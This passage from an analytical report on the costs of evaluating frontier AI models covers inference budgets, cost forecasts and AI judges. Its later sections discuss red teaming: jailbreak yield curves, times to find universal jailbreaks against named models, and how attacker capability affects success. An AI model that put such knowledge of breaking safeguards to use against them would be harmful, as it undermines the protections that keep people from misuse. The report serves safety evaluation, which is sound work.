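The failure of the AI-designed evaluations also suggests that AI cannot yet do all of the testers' work. If models could write good tests for their successors, replacing a test suite might cost less as models became more capable. For now, they can reduce only parts of the cost. Researchers are trying to train AI judges to estimate how long a task would take a person, which would remove the most expensive step. People would still have to check those estimates against some real timings, especially for the longest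 tasks.

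## How much compute each test needs

The third premise of the argument for growth is that each informative trial needs more compute as models improve. This premise is the easiest to measure, because testers can log every token a model uses. The measurements support it for tests that must stay informative about the best models. It is less clear how fast the compute per trial grows, and many tests still need little.

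### Success as a curve over the budget

Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Stopping a model early used to make little difference to test results, because models soon got stuck. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, this began to change with models released in November 2025, which could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual compute budget.

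AISI found that success on its hacking tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In its illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the same trend continued, reaching 55% would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

Later in 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the work to other subjects. In AISI's suite of narrow hacking tasks, about 8% required a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some required up to 50 million. The latest models scored higher still with more than 100 million.

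Success on an individual task changes more sharply with the token budget than the smooth overall curve does. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model needs for any one task varies little on a logarithmic scale. Its chance of success therefore stays low until the budget reaches a certain range, then climbs quickly. The average rises steadily because this range differs from task to task.

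Several short attempts cannot always replace a long one. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten failed attempts of 5 million tokens each would have looked like strong evidence that the models could not do it.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the later study, shows that the effect of inference compute depends on the test. Six models attempted each task in five public benchmarks ten times, with budgets well above the usual ones. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the largest.

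| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

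The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks. The software benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets were already large. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. That makes small budgets a particular problem for tests of hacking ability.

McFadyen and colleagues also give a way to check whether a budget was large enough. They measure how steep the curve still is at the end:

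g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here *B* is the largest budget tested, y(B) is the success rate at that budget in percentage points, and *g* is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve counts as having levelled off if *g* is below 1. If a model solves 60% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million, *g* is about 10, so the test has not reached the model's limit. On AISI's hacking tasks, *g* was still above 1 for all ten models at 50 million tokens, so even runs of that size give only a lower bound on what the models can do.

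### What newer models do with more tokens

AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget. It measured the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours at the current frontier.

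A small token budget also makes progress look slower. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that horizons on its hacking tasks doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. If the earlier estimate steepened by the same amount, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months. Testers who save money with a low limit may therefore underestimate models' capabilities and expect them to reach a threshold later than they will.

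McFadyen and colleagues found that on four of six benchmarks, newer models used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. An old test can therefore take less compute to run on newer models. New tests take more because they contain the harder tasks that these models have only just learned to solve.

The advantage of newer models also disappears when a test is too easy for them. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran several models on 39 hacking challenges with a limit on spending per attempt. Raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 increased the score of DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, from 76.1% to 86.4%. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 94.1%, but solved most of its challenges for less than $0.80. On a test of investigating attacks, doubling DeepSeek's limit to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

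### How tokens grow with task length

To predict the cost of future tests, testers need to know how many more tokens a longer task takes. AISI compared the two on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. For each task, it took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, whichever model produced it. The results roughly follow a power law:

tokens ∝ t^α

The number of tokens a task takes grows as *t*^α, where *t* is the time a skilled person needs to do it. AISI puts α at about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task twice as long takes about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

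AISI's rounded examples do not fit this range. They put a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, a one-hour task at millions and a week's work at billions. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies the human time by 60 and the tokens by about 1,000, which implies

α = ln 1,000 / ln 60 ≈ 1.7

Between a one-hour task and a 40-hour, week-long task, α would be about 1.9. Rounding is unlikely to explain the difference, because α would still be 1.1 even if the one-minute task took 10,000 tokens and the one-hour task only 1 million. Reading AISI's exponent as giving human time as a function of tokens doesn't explain it either, because α would then be between 1.0 and 1.4. AISI describes the work behind the exponent as forthcoming, so the discrepancy remains unresolved for now.

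Other evidence favours the lower range. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the tokens models used with the times of the fastest human solvers on a set of mathematical programming problems. The exponent was 0.64 for GPT-5.4 and below 1 for most of the other models and set-ups. AISI's simulated network attack also supports a lower exponent. If an hour's work takes 1 million tokens, the attack, a 20-hour task, should take 20 million with an exponent of 1 and about 160 million with an exponent of 1.7. The actual minimum was about 30 million.

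However, both studies may understate the slope because their data leave out long tasks that need more tokens than testers allowed. The Project Euler fit for GPT-5.4 includes only problems that the model solved at least half the time, and AISI's fit includes only tasks that some model solved within its budget.

The slope may also depend on how close a task is to the limit of a model's ability. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that models, like people, at first use tokens in proportion to the size of the task. Beyond some length, each further gain takes more and more compute. More capable models stay in the proportional range for longer.

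AISI's horizon figures fit this account. At the frontier, a 20-fold increase in token budget extended the 80% horizon only sevenfold, so the tokens needed rose as roughly the 1.5 power of task length. For the model whose horizon went from 40 minutes to 4 hours, the exponent was about 1.7. An exponent near 1 may therefore describe the fewest tokens that any capable model needs for a task, while a higher one describes the tokens needed to push a given model to its limit, which testers have to do if they want an upper bound on its ability.

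### The cost of following the horizon

Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, worked out what an exponent of about 1 means for a whole test. He measures a task's difficulty *x* as the base-2 logarithm of the human time in seconds, so each extra unit is a doubling of task length. The cost of one task is

c(x) = 2^(x/d)

where *d* is how many times the length must double for the cost to double once. From METR's data, after allowing for the lower cost of failed attempts, Bova estimated that *d* is about 1.

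His ideal test covers every difficulty from *b*, where the model succeeds 90% of the time, to *u*, where it succeeds 10% of the time. With *r* tasks for each doubling of length, the total cost is the area under the cost curve:

C = r × ∫ (from b to u) 2^(x/d) dx = (r × d / ln 2) × (2^(u/d) − 2^(b/d))

If the model's time horizon doubles and its success curve keeps the same shape, *b* and *u* both rise by one unit. With *d* = 1, both powers of two double, and so does the total compute. The number of tasks stays the same, but the compute needed to run them grows in proportion to the horizon.

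For example, if a model has a 10-hour horizon and a success curve with METR's β equal to 0.8, the ideal test uses tasks that range from 38 minutes to 156 hours. Tasks longer than 78 hours use half of the compute. If the tester has only 10% of the compute needed and drops the longest tasks first, the longest remaining task is about 16 hours.

Bova simulated how such cuts affect early warning. In his model, testers evaluate a new system every three months from 2025 to 2030 to find out when one crosses a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds (about 291 hours, or seven full-time working weeks). Time horizons double every seven months. He compared two ways of using the results.

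One is a weighted score in which harder tasks count for more. When the budget was well below the full amount, this score crossed the threshold late or never. For example, suppose a test has five levels, with success at each level weighted by its number, and a system at the threshold succeeds on 90%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of the tasks at levels 1 to 5. That system scores 5.4, so the tester sets the alarm at 5.4. If the tester can no longer run levels 4 and 5, the same system scores 3.9, and the alarm goes off only once a system gets 90% of the remaining points. If level 3 goes too, even a perfect system scores only 3, which is too low to set off the alarm.

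The other is METR's logistic estimator, the curve fit it uses to calculate time horizons. It does not count missing tasks as failures, and in Bova's simulation it detected the crossing on time even after large budget cuts.

This result is encouraging, but the simulated systems follow the same kind of curve that the estimator fits, and real systems may not. The wide intervals in METR's recent measurements also show how imprecise a fit becomes when there aren't enough long tasks. The estimator doesn't account for token limits either, so if long tasks fail because the model ran out of tokens, the fitted horizon will be too short.

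An earlier model, by Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, gives a simple formula for delays. Testers report the highest level of danger that any test detects, so their estimate can be too low but never too high. If tests detect danger at a constant rate *k* per unit of ability, the chance of noticing a system that is *y* units past the threshold is

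1 − e^(−ky)

For testers to have a 95% chance of noticing that a system has passed the threshold, *y* has to be about 3/*k*. If the unit is one doubling of the horizon and *k* is 2, the system can get 1.5 doublings past the threshold before they have that chance. Testers can halve this gap by doubling *k*. But if tasks at each level need twice as much compute as tasks at the level below, even keeping *k* constant at the frontier takes twice as much compute after every doubling.

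### Growth per year

Estimates of horizon growth differ. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the doubling time at seven months since 2019 and said it may have shortened to four months in 2024. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months is for hacking tasks, and the most recent doubling time Faisal cites is 3.6 months. The table shows how much the horizon grows in a year at each doubling time, and how much the tokens per trial grow if tasks lengthen as fast as the horizon. It also includes an intermediate doubling time of 4.3 months and uses 1.7 as the steepest plausible exponent.

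| Doubling time | Horizon | Tokens, α = 0.7 | Tokens, α = 1.0 | Tokens, α = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3× | 2.3× | 3.3× | 7.5× |
| 4.7 months | 5.9× | 3.5× | 5.9× | 20× |
| 4.3 months | 6.9× | 3.9× | 6.9× | 27× |
| 3.6 months | 10× | 5.0× | 10× | 51× |

AISI's costs give a starting point for converting this to money. With a limit of 50 million tokens, its runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The cost per token is low because an agent uses most of its tokens to reread its own earlier work. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) found that about 99% of the tokens in agent tasks were input, and about 95% of that input came from a cache. Providers usually charge less for cached input.

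McFadyen and colleagues used 71 of AISI's hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, for a total of 355 runs. At $10 a run, testing one model costs $3,550. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months and token prices stay the same, the cost of 355 runs grows as follows.

| Exponent | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $14,000 | $53,000 |
| 1.0 | $25,000 | $170,000 |
| 1.7 | $95,000 | $2.5 million |

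Even so, compute is not necessarily the main expense. The previous section's estimate for timing people on 30 tasks of 100 hours each was $0.9 million. Suppose an hour-long task takes 1 million tokens, at $1.20 per million, which is roughly the highest rate AISI's most expensive run could have cost if it used its whole budget. Six attempts at each of the 30 tasks would then cost about $22,000 with an exponent of 1, and about $540,000 with an exponent of 1.7. The cost of running the test comes close to the cost of timing people only with the higher exponent.

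This growth also applies only if testers need to measure how capable the best models are. If a developer needs to show that a model is below a fixed threshold of, say, 40 hours, tasks of about that length are enough for every generation. Those tasks need more compute only if newer models can make use of larger budgets on them. The main increase comes later, when models pass the threshold and the developer has to test for a higher one.

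### Why falling prices help less than they seem to

The price of a given level of ability is falling fast. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, reported that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives a lower figure of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Much of the decline comes from small models that developers train to imitate larger ones, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate these models' ability.

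If testers got the full benefit of falling prices, a ninefold fall would cut their bills by about a quarter each year, despite a 6.9-fold increase in tokens. With a fivefold fall, their bills would rise by about 40%.

But prices for a fixed ability fall largely because cheaper models catch up with older, more expensive ones. Someone testing a new flagship model can't save money by switching to a cheaper one, because they have to run the flagship itself. Price differences between models can be very large. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, notes that Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10.

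A model with low token prices can still be expensive to test. In the robot tasks of *OpenRUA* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest token prices of the models compared but cost $93.30 per successful task, against $18.90 and $11.20 for the others, because it used so many tokens and failed so often.

Cheaper tokens also help attackers. If the price falls tenfold, an attacker with $1,000 can buy ten times as many tokens. Testers who want to know what that attacker could achieve have to use ten times as many too, so each attempt still costs them $1,000. If a safety claim concerns attackers with limited money, no trial has to cost more than those attackers can spend. That limit can still be high. The novices in the example by Clymer and colleagues have up to $30,000 each, and 180 runs at that price would cost $5.4 million.

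Testers can look for a cheaper stopping point. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, uses the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. Attackers get the most for their money at the lowest point, but the model may be able to do more with a larger budget, and an attacker who needs only one success may be willing to pay far more.

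Cottier instead concludes from falling prices that an ability that appears only in very expensive runs today will soon be cheap enough for many people to use. If prices fall tenfold a year, a $1,000 run will cost $100 next year and $10 the year after. Testers therefore have a reason to spend more per attempt than current users would, especially if a model's weights are public, because the developer cannot withdraw it.

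### What agent tests cost now

According to Hugging Face, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs AI agents on standard benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, or less than $2 a run. Kassianik and colleagues paid $42 to run GPT-5.5 three times on each of their 39 hacking challenges.

Tests that are closer to real research cost much more. PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each attempt with OpenAI's o1 cost about $400 in model fees, and a complete evaluation cost about $9,500, including $1,320 for an AI judge to grade the results. Falling token prices would reduce only part of the cost of such tests. In MLE-Bench, which uses 75 machine-learning competitions, each attempt occupies a graphics processor for 24 hours, and the processors account for about half of the $5,500 cost of attempting every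 competition once.

Most of these figures are for one attempt per task, which is often too few. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent that succeeded on 60% of single attempts succeeded on all eight of eight attempts for only 25% of tasks. Running every task eight times would raise the cost of the leaderboard to about $320,000 and of PaperBench to more than $75,000 per agent. Whether testers need those repeats depends on the claim being tested. A developer who says that an agent behaves reliably has to show that it does so every time, but one success may be enough to refute the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

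The software around the model can affect the cost of a test as much as the number of repeats does. In one comparison of agent configurations, costs on identical tasks varied 33-fold, which equals almost two years of growth at 6.9 times a year. Spending more doesn't always improve results. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent scored 40% for $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171.

Current evaluation costs may also be low because testers give models too few resources. joelbkr points out in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that people attempting PaperBench had four times as much time as the AI agents. That was perhaps reasonable in April 2025, when the best models' results stopped improving after a few hours of work, but a fair comparison with newer models would cost more.

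### Smaller test sets

Testers can use far less compute on simple question-and-answer benchmarks. When researchers cut the compute for HELM, a large collection of such tests, by a factor of 100 to 200, the ranking of models stayed nearly the same. Another group reduced a 14,000-question benchmark to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. This works because many questions measure the same thing, so a model's answers to a few of them predict its answers to the rest.

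The savings are much smaller for agents. The best method in the Hugging Face article keeps only tasks that earlier agents solved 30% to 70% of the time, which cuts compute by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Each task is a long run whose result varies a lot by chance, so a tester cannot remove many tasks without losing information.

The methods also aim to preserve the ranking of models, while a safety claim depends on a model's absolute capability. Keeping only tasks of medium difficulty removes the ones that earlier agents nearly always failed, which a tester needs to set an upper limit on capability. Even where a method is suitable, it reduces costs only once. If costs grow 6.9-fold a year, that growth cancels a 2-fold saving in about four months, a 3.5-fold saving in about eight months, and a 200-fold saving in 2.7 years.

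Predicting the results of long runs from short ones might save more compute. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart from 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation took five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, or up to 27 billion in total. But they found it hard to predict which tasks a new model could solve that its predecessor could not, so testers still need long runs to find that out.

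Testers can also divide a budget more efficiently. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, let coding agents work on open-ended problems for up to 100 million tokens and compared their progress with simply starting again. They used Elo ratings, the scale on which chess players are ranked. If all attempts are independent, the best of the whole collection is equally likely to be any of them. A group of *n* attempts therefore beats a group of *m* with odds of *n* to *m*, which is a difference in rating of

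400 × log₁₀(n/m)

Ten times as many attempts therefore gain 400 points. The agents often gained more than this at first, because they built on their earlier work, but eventually they gained less. From then on, starting a new attempt was a better use of tokens than continuing an old one. On one packing puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355. Independent attempts would need about 4.6 times as many tokens to gain 264 points. The best way to divide tokens among sessions depends on the model and the task, so testers have to use some tokens to find it.

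### The limits of AI judges

When a program cannot score the results, testers can use another model as a judge. Judges make mistakes, so testers usually compare a sample of the judges' verdicts with human ones and correct for the difference. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used two AI judges to assess agents that might commit fraud or leak private data, and people labelled the agents' behaviour to check the judges.

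Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if such a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, correcting its verdicts with human labels on a random sample can at best halve the number of human labels needed. Collecting more verdicts from the judge does not raise this limit.

A favourable example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge is right 90% of the time. At best, the judge approves 80% of the answers, all of them correct, and rejects the other 20%, half of which are also correct. The variance of a single human label is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Once the testers know the judge's verdict, the remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so each human label used with the judge's verdicts is worth 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 labels used without them. Testers could save more by labelling only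 the rejected answers, but they would first have to know that the judge's approvals were always right.

This limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no stronger model to act as the judge. A stronger judge can also be expensive. Grading PaperBench with o1 instead of the smaller o3-mini would raise the cost from $66 to about $830 a paper. Grading all 20 papers would then cost $16,600, twice the model fees for the attempts.

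The limit on how much an AI judge can add to expert labels does not apply if judging is easier than doing the task. A judge with an answer key can be more accurate than the model it grades, and a hacking challenge needs no judge because a program can check whether the model found the hidden text. Open-ended tasks, such as designing an evaluation, have no answer key. If an AI judge can at best double the value of expert labels on these tasks, experts still have to read at least half as many results as they would without the judge.

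## What red teaming finds and what an unsuccessful search shows

A larger token budget lets a model show more of what it can do, but it adds little to a safeguard argument, because testers there have to find a way past the protections and the result depends on what they think to try. The fourth premise of the argument for growth is that this search takes more effort as models improve. To check that premise, and to interpret a search that finds nothing, testers need a way to relate what they found to how hard they looked.

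### Yield curves

A yield curve plots the number of different failures a search has found against the effort spent, in attempts, hours or dollars. Suppose a random attempt triggers failure *i* with probability *q_i*. After *n* independent attempts, the expected number of different failures found is

Y(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − q_i)^n]

The curve rises steeply at first because common failures turn up early, then flattens because later attempts mostly repeat them and the remaining failures are rare. For example, suppose the most common failure occurs once in 10 attempts, the next once in 100, and so on. The search should find about 0.8 failures in 10 attempts, 1.7 in 100, 2.7 in 1,000 and 3.7 in 10,000, so each further failure takes ten times as many attempts.

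In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) found a similar pattern in ordinary software. They tested almost 300 open-source programs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs until something breaks. Doubling the number of machines finds the same flaws in half the time, but the number of machines needed to find new flaws in the same time grows exponentially with the number of new flaws. If each extra flaw requires doubling the machines, ten extra flaws require about 1,000 times as many.

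This pattern favours attackers. An attacker who needs only one flaw finds it ten times sooner with ten times the machines, while a developer who wants to find every flaw first has to keep searching even when more effort turns up few new ones.

The result carries over to language models if the search generates its attempts in the same way throughout, the system stays fixed, and some failures are vastly rarer than others. Automated random search comes close to meeting these conditions, but an experienced searcher does not, because they can skip attempts that are unlikely to work.

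*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compared the two kinds of search. The researchers built candidate jailbreaks from a stock of 67 known components. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer chose another 500. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking.

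| Model | Found in 1,000 random candidates | Found in 500 expert-chosen candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The red teamer's experience raised the yield of working combinations per candidate 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. Many of these combinations share components, so the counts overstate the number of separate weaknesses. The expert's candidates did best in the same areas as the random ones, and Timm and colleagues concluded that expertise had made attacks on the same weak points more effective but had not uncovered new kinds of weakness. If that holds generally, testers can use a low-effort random search to decide where their experts should look.

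### Estimating what a search has missed

Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed a way to estimate what a sample has missed while breaking codes in the Second World War. If *f₁* is the number of kinds of failure that turned up exactly once in *n* attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is about

f₁ / n

The slope of the yield curve after n attempts is the chance that the next attempt finds a new kind of failure. Testers can estimate it by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by n, without knowing how likely any kind is. If q_i is the probability that an attempt finds kind i, the chance that the next attempt finds a new kind is Σ q_i(1 − q_i)^n. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is n × Σ q_i(1 − q_i)^(n − 1), and dividing it by n gives almost the same sum.

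Suppose a red team makes 10,000 random attempts and gets 60 harmful replies, which it sorts into 25 kinds. Twelve kinds turned up once, five turned up twice and eight turned up more often. The chance that the next attempt produces a new kind is about 12 in 10,000. Since the model fails in about 60 of every 10,000 attempts, about one in five further failures would be of a new kind. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough minimum for the number of unseen kinds, f₁²/(2f₂), where *f₁* is the number of kinds seen once and *f₂* the number seen twice. That minimum is about 14 here, so the team has found at most about two thirds of the kinds.

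If only one kind had appeared exactly once among the same 60 replies, the chance of finding a new kind would be 1 in 10,000, and more searching of this sort would be of little use. If the team had found no failures, the formula would give zero, and the rule of three would be a better guide.

Good-Turing estimation needs the same steady, independent sampling as Böhme and Falk's result, but people do not search that way. A red teamer who finds an attack that works tends to reuse it, so kinds of failure seen once become kinds seen many times, and the estimate of what remains comes out too low. A developer who fixes failures during the search also changes what is left to find.

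Testers must also decide which failures count as the same kind. If they count every wording separately, nearly every kind is seen only once and the search seems to have barely begun, but if they count all jailbreaks as one kind, it seems complete after the second success. The estimate also covers only failures that this search could produce, and an attacker with a different method samples from a different set of failures.

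### How long it takes to break a model

Most published evidence on human red teaming consists of times to a first success, not yield curves. The UK AI Security Institute has the longest record. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two systems released six months apart, both tested on whether they would help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first system, using a weakness that was already public, and over 7 hours to develop a new universal jailbreak for the second. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team, added comparisons by topic and by developer.

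| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems, six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Topic, same model (other harms, then biology) | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Developer, recent models | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The two times are rough measures, as Davies acknowledges, and depend partly on luck. If successes arrive at random, two systems that are equally hard to break would show a gap of 40-fold or more in a given direction about 2% of the time. The institute had also tested more than 30 systems and picked this pair as an illustration, which makes a large gap less surprising. The better evidence of real progress is that a publicly known weakness was enough to break the first system but not the second.

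The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, no matter how long it took. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave harmful information almost as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The figures from 2026 do not continue the rise. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team had taken about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain help with hacking. In July, OpenAI disclosed that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long agent tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI fixed the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

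These cases show that the time needed to jailbreak a system can stay level while developers put far more work into protection, but they concern hacking rather than biology, so they don't show that safeguards got worse. One explanation for the level times, from Davies, is that whenever defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. In February 2026, for example, UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Time to jailbreak therefore measures safeguards against the attack methods available at the time. If a later team with better tools also needs seven hours, the safeguards have improved.

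Public competitions have had similar results. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, pays members of the public to break them. Gray Swan (2025) reported that participants in a month-long challenge in spring 2025, run with the UK institute, made 1.8 million attempts and achieved 62,000 breaks, or one per 29 attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results, lists 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks for a challenge in November 2026, or one per 36. Breaks were not much rarer per attempt after 20 months of progress in AI, though the two events used different models and goals. A break on one request also achieves much less than a universal jailbreak.

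### Investment or capability

Researchers who measure robustness disagree about why some models are harder to break. Davies attributes the gains to developers' investment in safeguards, such as separate models that watch for harmful conversations. He used to hear that smarter models would understand when someone was trying to misuse them, but had seen little sign of it. UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

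That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. If the comparison covers the 22 models in the spring 2025 competition, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance, but a moderate real effect would be just as hard to rule out. The comparison of topics is stronger evidence for Davies's view because both times come from the same model, so general capability was held constant.

Grok 4.5 replaced Grok 4.3 in 2026. Timm and colleagues found that it eliminated the ten universal biology jailbreaks found in Grok 4.3 with expert guidance, but had a similar or larger number of universal jailbreaks in every other area. OpenAI reports that a later model, Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. Astra is also more capable, so this comparison alone can't show how much of the increase came from the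 new training and how much from greater capability.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment where language models attacked other language models in more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The researchers first removed the attackers' safety training so that the attackers would cooperate. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, using four methods that imitate human red teamers. The researchers kept the best method's result for each pair.

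More capable attackers did better, and more capable targets held out better. Success fell gradually as the target's ability approached that of the strongest attacker, then rapidly once the target was ahead. Panfilov and colleagues express the relationship through the gap between attacker and target on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. With *a* and *t* as the two scores, and logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)], their median fit is

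logit(success) = 1.73 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79

They used it to forecast the success of human red teamers, whom they assumed to score 89.8%. The fit gives the following values.

| Target's score | Requests on which the attacker succeeds | Requests tried per success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 89.8% (equal to the attacker) | 31% | 3.2 |
| 95% | 11% | 9 |
| 98% | 2% | 44 |

If this is right, a red team of fixed ability needs about 14 times as much effort per success against a target at 98% as against one at its own level.

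Both findings can be true, because capability changes the gap in the formula, while investment in safeguards changes the constant at the end, which is −0.79 for the median model. Panfilov and colleagues found such shifts in Llama models. The Llama 3 family was harder to break than expected from its capability, and four early Llama models were so robust that the researchers left them out of the fit to targets' vulnerability. They suspect heavy safety training was the cause. Later Llama models returned to the general trend.

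The two studies also differ in what they vary. The pairings use models ranging from tiny ones to OpenAI's o3, which differ enormously in capability. The competition tests models against the same crowd of people. If those models differ less in ability than in the quality of their safeguards, the safeguards will account for most of the differences in their results.

The forecast for human red teamers is the weakest part of the capability argument. It assumes that a person behaves like a language model with the same test score. But people can use automated tools, and they apply what they learn from one success to the next request, which the four methods mostly do not do. A multiple-choice test also cannot measure improvement beyond a perfect score, so the scale becomes unreliable at the top, where the forecast matters most. The UK institute was still succeeding within hours in 2026, with no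 sign yet that skilled people with good tools are becoming less effective.

The two explanations have different consequences for testers' budgets. If investment is the main cause, the effort needed to break a model depends on the safeguards its developer has built, and a highly capable model with poor safeguards takes minutes to break. Effort then rises with capability only because developers protect more dangerous models better. It rises unevenly across topics and in jumps, such as when a developer adds a new layer of monitoring. Red teamers can also spend less effort on badly defended systems, since one quick success is enough to show that the safeguards are inadequate.

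If the capability gap is the main cause, human effort has to grow with every generation, whatever the developer does, and testers will eventually need AI attackers. The developer can always use the new model itself, with its safeguards removed, as the attacker. The gap is then zero, and the formula predicts the same 31% success rate for every generation. Real attackers usually have to rely on somewhat weaker public models. UK AISI found in 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

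That lag protects new models for only a few months. When someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, attackers can use it against systems already deployed, so Panfilov and colleagues recommend testing those systems again. Other developers' progress therefore keeps creating testing work even if the deployed model never changes.

### What hours without success prove

Suppose a team searches for *T* hours and finds no jailbreak. If successes occur at a constant rate, the rule of three applies to hours as it does to trials, so the team can say with 95% confidence that people like them would need more than *T*/3 hours, on average, to find one.

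After 300 hours without success, the lower bound on the average search time is 100 hours. An equally skilled attacker with 10 hours would have less than a 10% chance of success, but 1,000 such attackers could expect up to 100 successes between them. In the earlier example, a model saves an attacker 700 hours. Showing that the average search takes longer than that would require 2,100 hours without success, about a year's work for one person.

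A successful search also gives only a loose estimate of the average time needed to succeed. If one expert succeeds after 7 hours, the 95% interval for that average runs from about 2 to 280 hours. Several independent attempts on the same system would narrow the interval but take several times as much work.

The constant rate is a simplification. Searchers become more likely to succeed as they learn and less likely as they run out of ideas. If the team has run out of ideas, its last 200 hours add little evidence about the model, because finding nothing is then mostly a result of having nothing new to try.

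The hours spent searching therefore support a bound on the effort attackers need under a threat model, which states who is attacking and with what skill, tools and access. They do not give a failure rate, because people who copy a published jailbreak do not have to search.

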